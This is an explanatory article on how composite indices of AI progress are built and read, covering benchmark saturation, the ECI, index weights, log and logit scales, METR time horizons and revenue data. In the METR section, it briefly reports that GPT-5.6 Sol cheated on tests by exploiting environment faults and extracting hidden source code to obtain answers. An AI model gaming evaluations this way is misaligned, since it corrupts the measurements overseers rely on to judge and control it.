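# Composite indices of AI progress: what they measure and whether they show acceleration

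## What is a composite index of AI progress, and why use log scales?

A composite index of AI progress is one number that researchers compute by a fixed rule from several measures of AI systems. These measures are usually test scores, but they can also include the computing power used to train a model, the length of the tasks it can finish, or the money and users it attracts. A consumer price index similarly combines the prices of many goods so that economists can compare one year with the next. People who build AI indices want that kind of comparison, mostly to learn whether progress is steady or getting faster.

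Most of these indices start from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as answering physics questions or fixing bugs in real software, that researchers use to score AI models.

### Why a single benchmark cannot show a long trend

A benchmark can distinguish between models only if it is neither much too hard nor much too easy for them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), a project of the research organisation Epoch AI with researchers from Google DeepMind, describes the relation between a model's capability and its score as an S-curve. At the flat bottom, a bad model and a very bad one both score zero, or the score expected from guessing (25% on a multiple-choice test with four options). In the middle, the score rises with capability. At the flat top, a good model and a much better one both score so close to 100% that the benchmark no longer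 distinguishes them, a condition researchers call saturation.

Models now move quickly through the middle of a test's score range. Most models did poorly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of undergraduate-level knowledge, when it appeared in 2020, but the leading ones had nearly perfect scores by 2024, according to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, scores rose from 60% to nearly 100% in one year, according to Stanford University's annual survey of the field, as reported in The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress*.

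AI models went from solving almost none of FrontierMath Tier 4, the top level of a very hard mathematics benchmark, to solving nearly all of it in less than a year. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* page, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, scored 5%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 32% a few weeks later. The Decoder reported scores of about 75% for GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, and about 88% for Claude Fable 5, released in June. OpenAI then announced a score of 98% for GPT-6 Astra in its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*.

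Anyone who plotted Tier 4 alone would wrongly conclude that progress surged when scores climbed from 32% to 75% in about four months, then slowed when they climbed from 88% to 98% over the following months. The S-curve would produce both effects even if the models had improved at a constant pace. Epoch AI explains in its notes on its own index that a benchmark with a steep curve saturates soon, while one with a shallow curve can rank models over a wider range of ability. Even a benchmark with a shallow curve eventually stops distinguishing better models from worse ones.

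Missing scores cause a separate problem, because developers and testers do not run every model on every benchmark. In Epoch AI's comparison of GPT-5.2 with three rivals from late 2025, two of the rivals, GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, have no benchmark in common. GPT-5 Pro has scores of 48%, 56% and 20% on chess puzzles and mathematics, while Gemini 3 Pro has scores of 93% and 73% on science questions and software repair. The two models are close (two points apart on Epoch AI's index), but a plain average of the available scores gives 41% for GPT-5 Pro and 83% for Gemini 3 Pro, because GPT-5 Pro was tested on harder benchmarks.

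Sources can report different scores on the same benchmark. The best SWE-bench Verified score on that Epoch AI page is 83%, while Stanford's survey reports nearly 100%. Ho and colleagues warn that estimates of capability can vary with how testers run the evaluation, and a trend line that mixed the two sources would show the difference between them as a change in the models.

### The main indices

Merging many measures is a way around these limits. As one benchmark saturates, a harder one takes over, and models that took both tests link the two. Four indices come up most often in arguments about the pace of AI:

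- The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is Epoch AI's public index, which places models on a single "general capability" scale using Epoch AI's collection of 41 benchmarks.
- The AECI is Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which adds many internal benchmarks and unreleased models.
- The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index comes from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, which combines the results of tests that it runs itself.
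- Google DeepMind's internal capability index is the measure by which Google's AI laboratory follows its own progress.

The two public indices handle missing tests differently. Epoch AI collects scores from many sources and uses a statistical model to infer how hard each benchmark is from the overlaps among them, so an AI model needs scores on only four benchmarks to get an ECI value. Artificial Analysis runs its own tests in a standard way, which avoids mixing incompatible scores, but it must replace the tests as they saturate. In January 2026, version 4.0 of its index replaced three older tests with three harder ones, and the top score fell from 73 to 50, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark*. The models had not got worse, so a chart that joined the old scores to the new ones would show a false decline.

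Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index by November 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was second, five points above GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). This ranking helps buyers choose between current models. The ECI is better for measuring trends over years because it is designed to span generations of benchmarks.

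The units of the ECI are arbitrary, like degrees on a thermometer. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing two scores, 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and 150 for GPT-5 (August 2025). The data determine every other score, and there is no maximum. Epoch AI refits the whole scale whenever new results arrive, so a model's score can change after publication. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in Lee's initial analysis, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, and 169 in Epoch AI's November 2026 newsletter. A three-point difference matters when progress has recently been about 14 points a year, so a careful comparison takes both scores from the same edition of the index.

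### How a log scale works

Many of the quantities people track in AI, such as computing power and the length of task a model can complete, grow by multiplication. On an ordinary chart, such a quantity stays near zero for years and then rises steeply, whether or not its growth rate has changed. Analysts therefore use a log scale, on which equal distances represent equal multiplications, so the distance from 1 to 2 is the same as the distance from 500 to 1,000.

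The table shows two invented quantities over three years. The "log₂" columns give the number of doublings since the start, which is the point's height on a log scale.

| Year | Quantity A | Gain in A | log₂ of A | Quantity B | Gain in B | log₂ of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – | 0 | 1 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 30 | 24 | 4.9 |

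Quantity A doubles every year. Its absolute gains grow (1, then 2, then 4), but its height on the log scale rises by 1 each year, so its points lie on a straight line and show no acceleration on this scale. Quantity B doubles, then triples, then grows fivefold. Its height rises by 1, then 1.6, then 2.3, so its line bends upward, which shows acceleration.

A quantity that starts at x₀ and doubles every T years has the value x(t) = x₀ · 2^(t/T) after t years. Taking logarithms gives log₂ x(t) = log₂ x₀ + t/T, which is the equation of a straight line with slope 1/T, so a shorter doubling time makes a steeper line. A quantity that multiplies by g each year has a doubling time of ln 2 / ln g years.

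Growth in the supply of AI chips can look very different on linear and log scales. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. The formula gives a doubling time of less than five months for 2023 and nine months since 2024. If quarterly additions were 1 unit at the start of 2023, they would be 6 a year later and 15 the year after that, a gain of 5 followed by a gain of 9. The second gain is larger in absolute terms, but the slope on a log scale has fallen by about half, which is a sharp deceleration.

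Both descriptions are true, and which one matters depends on the question. An electricity company needs to know the actual number of chips because it has to power them. Someone who asks whether the process behind the growth has changed will look at the slope on a log scale. Steady exponential growth is not evidence of such a change, however large the latest increase.

The ECI needs no further logarithm because Epoch AI already treats its scale as linear. In theory, a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. By Epoch AI's rough conversion, a gain of 5 points when the index launched corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon measured by the evaluation group METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that it completes with a 50% success rate. At least at that time, equal steps on the ECI matched equal multiplications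 of task length, so a straight line on an ECI chart is comparable to a straight line on a log chart of time horizons. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) accordingly takes the logarithm of METR's figures before fitting trends and leaves the ECI as it is.

### Frontier models, slopes and breakpoints

A trend line also depends on which models go into it. Companies release small, cheap models alongside their best ones. In March 2026, for example, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro, which scores 159 on the ECI, and GPT-5.4 Nano, which scores 146. An average over all releases would shift with the number of small models released. Analysts usually avoid this by fitting the line only to frontier models, which are those that score higher than every model released before them. Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro qualified in November 2025 with a score of 153. Claude Opus 4.5 came out six days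 later and scored 150, so it did not qualify, although it was among the strongest models in the world.

The frontier therefore rises in steps, and the steps now come more often. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year after its launch in March 2023, and that the median stay at the top since then has been about seven weeks. GPT-5.2 ranked second when it came out in December 2025, and less than a year later Epoch AI ranked it 44th. Frequent changes of leader do not by themselves mean that the frontier is rising quickly, because each new leader may beat the last by less.

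As of late 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 holds the highest ECI score on record, 174. Bogaart and colleagues reported the score two days after the model's release on 9 November. The previous high was 169, set by GPT-6 Astra. Hong (2026) notes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that GPT-6.2 Astra has since joined Fable 5.2 at the top of the index.

A score of 174 or a slope of 14 points a year means nothing alone, because Epoch AI could have chosen units that made the slope 1.4 or 140. The ratio of two slopes is meaningful because it is the same in any units. If the frontier rose by 6 points a year and then by 12, the slope ratio is 2. A breakpoint is the date at which a fitted trend line changes slope. Epoch AI placed one in April 2024, after which the best ECI score rose 90% faster than before, a slope ratio of 1.9.

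### Why a bend matters

Forecasters extend the trend line, so even a modest change in slope soon changes the forecast a lot. Epoch AI fits one trend to the frontier of older models and another to the frontier of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer and which first appeared in September 2024. The older trend rises by about 6 points a year and the newer one by 14. Extended to 1 January 2027, the older trend reaches roughly 147, a little below the score of GPT-5, which people were already using in August 2025. The newer trend reaches 170. The gap between the two forecasts is larger than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

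Epoch AI's newer forecast also has a wide margin, with a 90% prediction interval of 166 to 176 for a new frontier model on that date, assuming the trend continues without another break.

A bend could also be a warning that AI systems are doing the work of AI researchers and improving their successors faster and faster. Ho and colleagues propose to watch for this by looking for acceleration in capability scores. Some AI companies' safety frameworks, which set out when a model needs stronger safeguards, also treat a marked rise in the pace of progress as a trigger. In simulations, Ho and colleagues reliably detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. But the simulated speed-up began abruptly at a single point, and they expect that a real one might be more gradual and require other methods.

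## What do compute, benchmark, task-horizon and usage figures each measure?

Benchmark scores and task-horizon figures measure what a model can do. Compute figures measure how much computation developers use to train it. Usage figures, such as revenue, measure how much customers use or spend on it, which depends on price and availability as well as ability.

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. Researchers usually estimate the total with an approximation:

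training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of text (often a short word or part of a longer one) that it learns from. The 6 is the rough number of operations per parameter per token. When the model processes a token, the computer multiplies each parameter by an incoming value and adds the product to a running total, which is two operations. The computer then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more.

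Meta reports that Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took about 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

A second method multiplies the hours of chip time by the speed at which the chips ran. Meta reported about 30.8 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, which have a top speed of just under 10¹⁵ operations per second, and the training ran at about 40% of that speed. This gives about 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is 16% more than the first method gives, which is good agreement for this kind of estimate.

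Training compute is harder to estimate for the leading closed models because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google rarely publish the size of their best models or the amount of text used to train them. Outsiders have to multiply three guesses: the number of chips, based on the company's known supply; the length of the training run, based on release dates; and the efficiency, based on what other companies have disclosed. If each guess is 1.5 times too high, the estimate is 1.5³, or about 3.4, times too high. An error of that size hardly matters on a chart that covers ten years of exponential growth, but it can easily create or hide a change of slope among the last few models.

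The formula also suits recent training methods less well. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those should be counted. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its graded attempts at problems. Generating those attempts also takes computing power, and developers may discard many of them, so the number of tokens the model learned from understates the computing power used.

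Even an exact figure for training compute would measure only an input. Developers keep finding better data and training methods, so the same number of FLOP produces a more capable model than it did a few years ago. Training compute also excludes the compute a model uses to answer, which can be large for reasoning models. A log scale suits training compute because developers increase it by multiplication.

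### Benchmark scores and the logit

A benchmark score is usually the percentage of tasks that a model gets right. It cannot go below 0% or above 100%, so a log scale does not suit it. A model that scores 60%, for example, cannot double its score. The size of an improvement on a log scale also depends on whether successes or failures are plotted. A model that goes from 98% to 99% has raised its successes by about 1% and halved its failures.

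The logit treats the two ends alike. For a score p, written as a fraction, it is

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The fraction inside the brackets is the odds of success. A model that gets 90% of tasks right has odds of 0.9 to 0.1, or 9 to 1.

| Score | Odds of success | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 to 9 | −2.20 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 2.20 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 4.60 |

Raising a score from 90% to 99% adds 2.40 to its logit, slightly more than the 2.20 added by raising it from 50% to 90%. If a benchmark's S-curve has the standard logistic shape, steady improvement appears as a straight line on the logit scale.

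However, this logit correction magnifies small chance differences in scores near 0% and 100%. On a test of 100 questions, one more right answer raises the logit by 0.04 for a model that had 50 right and by 0.70 for a model that had 98 right. A perfect score has no finite logit.

The logit also treats 0% and 100% as the real limits, but they often aren't. On MMLU, guessing sets a floor of 25%, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that errors in about 6.5% of the questions put the ceiling near 93%. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025, a gain of 0.37 on the ordinary logit. Rescaling the scores first, so that 25% counts as zero and 93% as full marks, makes the gain 0.92, two and a half times as large. The choice of limits could therefore change whether progress appears to have sped up. Lee also warns that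 score differences in this range may be noise.

Another problem is that benchmark developers prefer tasks that a computer can grade. On SWE-bench Verified, the test of software repair, a model succeeds if its code passes automatic tests. METR's *Notes* summarise a study from March 2026 in which the software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed. Hong tested six models, including the two at the top of the ECI, on real work from Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee.

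### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon has no fixed maximum, because it expresses ability as an amount of human working time. Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. The procedure has four steps:

1. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks as fast as they can, and times them. The set it introduced in January 2026 had 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They range from a question about programming that takes seconds to jobs that take more than a day. Each task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which is an average taken on a log scale.
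2. METR gives the model the same tasks, along with software tools, and runs it about six times on each. A program marks each run as a success or a failure, and reviewers look for cheating.
3. METR fits a logistic curve that relates the model's chance of success to the log of the task's length.
4. METR reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The third step uses the logit again. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve as

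ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log₂(t)

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. A higher α means a more capable model, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the time horizon is t = 2^(α/β).

A hypothetical model with α = 1 and β = 0.5, with t measured in hours, has a horizon of 2², or 4 hours. It has a 73% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 27% chance of completing a 16-hour task. Its chance of success reaches 80% only when tasks are as short as 35 minutes, so the model would seem much less impressive to a user who needs reliable results.

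Real models have similar gaps between their 50% and 80% horizons. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which takes its figures from METR's data file, lists Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours for 50% success and 70 minutes for 80%. It lists Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at about 6.4 hours and 90 minutes. Claude is therefore far ahead at 50% but slightly behind at 80%, although the intervals around these figures are too wide for either ranking to be secure. Some of the gap between the two horizons comes from the choice of curve. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) calculated that other reasonable curves would cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

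### What a time horizon does and does not mean

The two hours in a two-hour time horizon are the time a person would need for the task, though people often take them to mean how long a model can work alone. Models usually finish much sooner. A model with this horizon also doesn't have an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

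The people in the comparison are skilled but new to the task, as a freelancer or a recent hire would be. Someone who already knows the code might need much less time. Horizons vary even more with the kind of work. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) reported that horizons for visual computer use, such as clicking through a website, were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

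Some of the human times are estimates rather than measurements. Nguyen and Fithian found that 29% of the 228 tasks had no valid human time, so METR used an expert's estimate. Measured times are scarcest for long tasks. When METR (2026) announced this set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, it had human timings for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. Changing the tasks also changed the results substantially. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% compared with the previous set, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%.

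Most of these errors affect the level of the line more than its slope. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the pseudonymous LessWrong writer ErnestScribbler, reanalysed METR's data. METR leaves out the times of people who failed a task. Accounting for those failures raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%, but no version of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. This is more reassuring about the long trend than about recent changes of pace, because an error confined to the longest tasks would affect only the newest models. METR has acknowledged that it could be misjudging the acceleration of 2025 for this reason.

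The natural scale for a time horizon is the log of human time, but equal steps on that scale may not be equally hard for AI. Nguyen and Fithian estimated the shape of the relationship between task length and difficulty from the data, and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

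### The ceiling of 2026

METR can measure a model's time horizon only if it has tasks that the model fails, and by spring 2026 it was running out of them. METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks took people 16 hours or longer, as Metavert notes, and none took more than 30 hours. In May, METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks.

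Lee explains that the interval widens when METR's tasks become too easy for a model, because the model fails too few of them to show where its ability ends. METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's task horizon at about 14.5 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed this to 8 or 20 hours.

Cheating made the task horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hard to measure. In tests by METR (2026) in June, the model exploited faults in the test environment more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with its standard setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. Its estimated horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating runs as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. The 71-hour estimate had a 95% interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR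 considered none of these estimates robust, and judged from other evidence that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. An index that automatically included one of these estimates could show a huge jump or no jump, depending on how the cheating runs were counted.

METR responded with new tasks in an update published on 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set, as well as more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker on tasks that required judgement. When METR asked models to design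 new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Adding longer tasks allows longer horizons to be measured, but these tasks are hard to time and grade. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Long projects also tend to involve other people and changing goals, and experts may disagree about whether the result is any good. A single horizon measured on software tasks with clear answers is weak evidence of how well AI can handle such projects.

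### Users, tokens and revenue

Usage figures come from companies' announcements and financial accounts, or from services that pass customers' requests on to models. Their advantage is that nobody has to invent a test, because customers decide whether a model is worth using for their own work. But those decisions also depend on the model's price, what else is available and whether customers have heard of it.

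Usage can be measured in users, tokens or revenue, and each measures something slightly different. The number of users shows how widely a product has spread, but someone who asks one question a month counts the same as someone who works with it all day. The number of tokens reflects how heavily people use it, but also rises when models reason at greater length before they answer, even if people ask for nothing more. Revenue is price multiplied by quantity, so if a company halves its price per token and customers use three times as many tokens, revenue rises by only half.

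The price may also be a poor guide to what the work is worth. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, argues that the price is more likely to be too low than too high, because companies have to compete with free and cheap open models. If so, revenue understates the value of AI. Limited supply can have the same effect. A company short of chips has to limit its customers or charge them more, and usage can jump when a new data centre opens, even though the model has not changed.

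Combined revenue can also accelerate when no single company's growth has sped up. According to Todd, OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. If one company starts with revenue of 10 and triples it every year, while another starts with 1 and grows tenfold, their combined revenue goes from 11 to 40, 190 and 1,270. It grows 3.6-fold, then 4.8-fold, then 6.7-fold, so it bends upward on a log chart. The total really is accelerating, but only because the faster-growing company is becoming a larger share of it, and the bend will fade once that company dominates. Any sum of exponentials with different growth rates behaves this way.

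Usage also affects the inputs because, as Todd points out, more revenue means more money for compute. An index that includes both revenue and training compute therefore partly counts the same thing twice. A log scale suits revenue and tokens, which can keep multiplying for many years. It suits the number of users only while most people are not yet users, because that number cannot exceed the population.

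| Kind of figure | Figure | How researchers obtain it | Natural scale | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Training compute | Parameters and tokens, or chips and time | Log | Misses better methods; rough for closed models |
| Capability | Benchmark score | Share of tasks a model gets right | Logit | Saturates; favours work that is easy to grade |
| Capability | Time horizon | Model's success rate against human task times | Log of human time | Covers mostly software; unreliable above the longest tasks |
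| Adoption | Users, tokens and revenue | Company reports and service records | Log, until users near the whole population | Changes with price, supply and the mix of companies |

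## How do weights and scaling choices shape an index?

Compute, benchmark scores, time horizons and usage come in different units, so anyone who combines them into an index has to decide how to rescale, average and weight them. These decisions can change the slope of the index, and some can add or remove a bend.

### Weighted averages

In a weighted average, each score s is multiplied by a weight w and the results are added. The weights sum to 1:

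index = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …

The current version of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, 5.0.1, dates from November 2026. It groups nine tests into four categories, each with a quarter of the total weight.

| Category | Test | Task | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Business projects with thousands of files | 15% |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across several business apps | 5% |
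| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | Questions about long professional documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source software | 15% |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Jobs done through a computer's command line | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific jobs done through a command line | 15% |
| Science | CritPt v2 | Hard physics problems | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Factual questions (10% for accuracy, 5% for avoiding false answers) | 15% |
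| General | HLE-Diamond | Very hard questions from many subjects | 10% |

Artificial Analysis reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 59.1% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 39.9%. At a weight of 10%, this 19-point lead adds 1.9 points to the difference between their index scores.

AA-Briefcase needs an extra step because its result is an Elo rating, a number calculated from head-to-head comparisons, as in chess. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating, divides by 2,000 and limits the result to between 0 and 1. The divisor acts as a second, less visible weight. A lead of 85 Elo points, about what GPT-6 Astra had over GPT-5.6 Sol in September, contributes 0.6 index points, but would contribute 1.3 if the company divided by 1,000.

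The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, calls weights value judgements whatever method produces them, including equal weighting and statistical methods such as principal component analysis. If all nine tests in the Artificial Analysis index counted equally, knowledge work would make up 33% of the index and the other categories 22% each, because knowledge work has three tests and the others have two. Artificial Analysis has changed its weights several times. The category for agents, now called knowledge work, had 25% of the weight in January 2026, 34% in June, 30% in September and 25% again from October.

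Overlap between measures also affects the weights. According to the handbook, if two measures track the same thing, that thing receives the weight of both. Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science both involve working through a command line, so command-line skill could influence up to 25% of the index. But a high correlation doesn't prove that one measure is redundant. In the handbook's example, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88, yet they arguably measure different things.

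### Geometric means

A weighted average suits scores with a common range, such as 0 to 100%, but not quantities that grow by multiplication. A plain average of such quantities can curve upward on a log chart even if none of them has sped up, just as the combined revenue of two companies can when each grows at its own steady rate.

The geometric mean avoids this problem. It multiplies the quantities together, each raised to the power of its weight:

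G = x₁^w₁ · x₂^w₂ · …

The log of a weighted geometric mean G is the weighted average of the logs of its components, log G = w₁ log x₁ + w₂ log x₂ + …. If three quantities grow threefold, fourfold and eightfold a year, their geometric mean with equal weights grows 4.58-fold a year (the cube root of 3 × 4 × 8), which is a straight line on a log chart. Changing the units doesn't affect the slope. For example, stating time horizons in minutes instead of hours multiplies G by a constant, which moves the whole line up.

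The geometric mean handles scores near zero poorly, because a single zero makes the whole product zero. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) applied both the arithmetic and the geometric mean to the same ten scores for abilities such as reasoning, memory and vision. The arithmetic mean was 27% for GPT-4 and 58% for GPT-5. The geometric mean was about 0% for GPT-4 and 16% for GPT-5, which scored zero on storing long-term memories.

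Fourati regards this severity as partly justified, since a system with no long-term memory is not generally intelligent however good its mathematics is. But the 16% also depends on Fourati's choice to replace zeros with one millionth, which keeps the product above zero. A floor of 1% would be 10,000 times higher and, with ten scores, would multiply GPT-5's result by 10,000^(1/10), or about 2.5, to about 40%. Fourati's preferred measure averages the results of a range of means, from lenient to strict, and gives GPT-4 7% and GPT-5 24%.

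### What re-basing does to a trend

Re-basing means replacing some of an index's tests or changing their weights. Artificial Analysis re-bases its index when tests saturate and to make it harder to game. In September 2026, version 4.2 dropped a saturated science test and raised the weight of tests with private questions or answers from 20% to 40% (Artificial Analysis, 2026), and version 4.3 followed three days later.

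The table shows how the scores of unchanged models fell. The figures come from Artificial Analysis' announcements, including one on version 4.1 (2026) and *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026), and from two news reports, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* and TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*.

| Model | Version 4.0 | Version 4.1 or 4.1.1 | Version 4.2 | Version 4.3 |
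|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 65 | 60 | – | 50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 59 | about 51 | 47 |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | 63 | – | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 66 | 57 | 53 |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 61 | 55 | 53 |

A chart of the top score would fall from 66 to 53 within about a week in September, then rise to 65 in November, the score that PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports for Claude Fable 5.2. Artificial Analysis moved to version 5 of its index between the last two scores, so the 12-point rise in two months is not by itself evidence of a surge.

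Shifting the old scores down by a fixed amount would not repair the series, because the size of the shift depends on which model the analyst uses to join the versions. Between version 4.1 or 4.1.1 and version 4.3, GPT-6 Astra lost 8 points and Claude Fable 5.1 lost 13. The new tests also roughly tripled GPT-6 Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol, from about 2 points on the oldest version that included both to 4 on version 4.2 and 6 on version 4.3.

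The blogger datamager tried a different fix after noticing that the top score had fallen from 69 in August 2025 to 61 about a year later. Using archived scores from four editions of the index, datamager held the estimated abilities of older models constant and used them to estimate the difficulty of new tests. This applies item response theory, which the ECI also uses. When datamager re-estimated old models from new tests, their scores stayed within 1%, while the same change of version had moved the published scores by about 30% on average. The method can produce a long trend, but it assumes that old and new tests measure the same ability.

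### What a doubling of a mixture means

An illustrative index could combine three quantities that people use to track AI. Suppose that training compute grows fourfold a year, the time horizon doubles every four months and usage grows threefold a year. These rates are 2, 3 and 1.58 doublings a year, so an index that averages the logs of the three quantities with equal weights rises by (2 + 3 + 1.58) / 3 = 2.19 doublings a year.

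The third column of the next table shows the slope under other weights. The last column gives the index's slope ratio, assuming that the time horizon used to double only every seven months (1.71 doublings a year) while compute and usage grew at a constant pace throughout.

| Weights (compute / horizon / usage) | What the weights favour | Doublings a year now | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ⅓ / ⅓ / ⅓ | Nothing | 2.19 | 1.24 |
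| 50% / 25% / 25% | Compute | 2.15 | 1.18 |
| 25% / 50% / 25% | Time horizon | 2.40 | 1.37 |
| 25% / 25% / 50% | Usage | 2.04 | 1.19 |
| 0 / 100% / 0 | Time horizon only | 3.00 | 1.75 |
| 50% / 0 / 50% | Compute and usage only | 1.79 | 1.00 |

If every component is a straight line on the log scale, fixed weights cannot produce a bend in the index. But if one component speeds up, the weights determine how much of its acceleration appears in the index. In this example, the slope ratio can be anything from 1 to 1.75.

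A "doubling" of such an index is also hard to interpret. With equal weights, the index doubles if compute, time horizon and usage all double. It also doubles if compute grows eightfold and nothing else changes, even if the extra compute produced no better model. The OECD handbook stresses that weights in this kind of index are trade-offs that set how much of one component makes up for the loss of another. Equal weights here imply that doubling usage makes up for halving the length of task that AI can complete. Few people would accept that trade, and it isn't obvious what rate they would accept.

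This may be part of the reason why no index that pools compute, benchmark scores, time horizons and usage is in wide use. A few proposals combine some of them:

- Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, proposes a weighted geometric mean of ten qualities, including autonomy, planning and economic output, but demonstrates it only on synthetic data.
- Barr (2026), in *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)*, uses benchmark scores and time horizons to estimate how far AI could transform an industry. The resulting index rates industries and companies, so it does not track AI progress itself.
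- Vyas combines existing indices, including the ECI and the Artificial Analysis index, but all of them measure capability.

### Standardising and its side effect

Analysts often standardise measures before combining them. They subtract a series' mean from each value and divide the result by the series' standard deviation, which measures how widely the values spread around the mean. Every series then has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, whatever its original units. This works well for comparing countries in a single year, the kind of task the OECD handbook is designed for. When the aim is to study trends, standardising removes the differences in growth rate that the analyst may want to measure.

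The reason follows from a short calculation:

1. Take the log of a quantity that grows steadily, so that y = a + bt, and observe it evenly over a window of T years.
2. The mean of y is its value at the middle of the window. A point u years from the middle differs from the mean by bu.
3. The average of u² over the window is T²/12, so the standard deviation of y is bT/√12.
4. Dividing the slope b by this standard deviation gives √12/T.

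The growth rate b cancels out, so every steadily rising series gets the same slope. Over four years, a quantity that doubles every four months grows 4,096-fold, while one that doubles every four years grows twofold. Once standardised, both rise from −1.73 to +1.73, or 0.87 a year.

An equal average of standardised series therefore weights each series in inverse proportion to its growth. In the example above, usage would get 43% of the weight, compute 34% and the time horizon, which grows fastest, only 23%.

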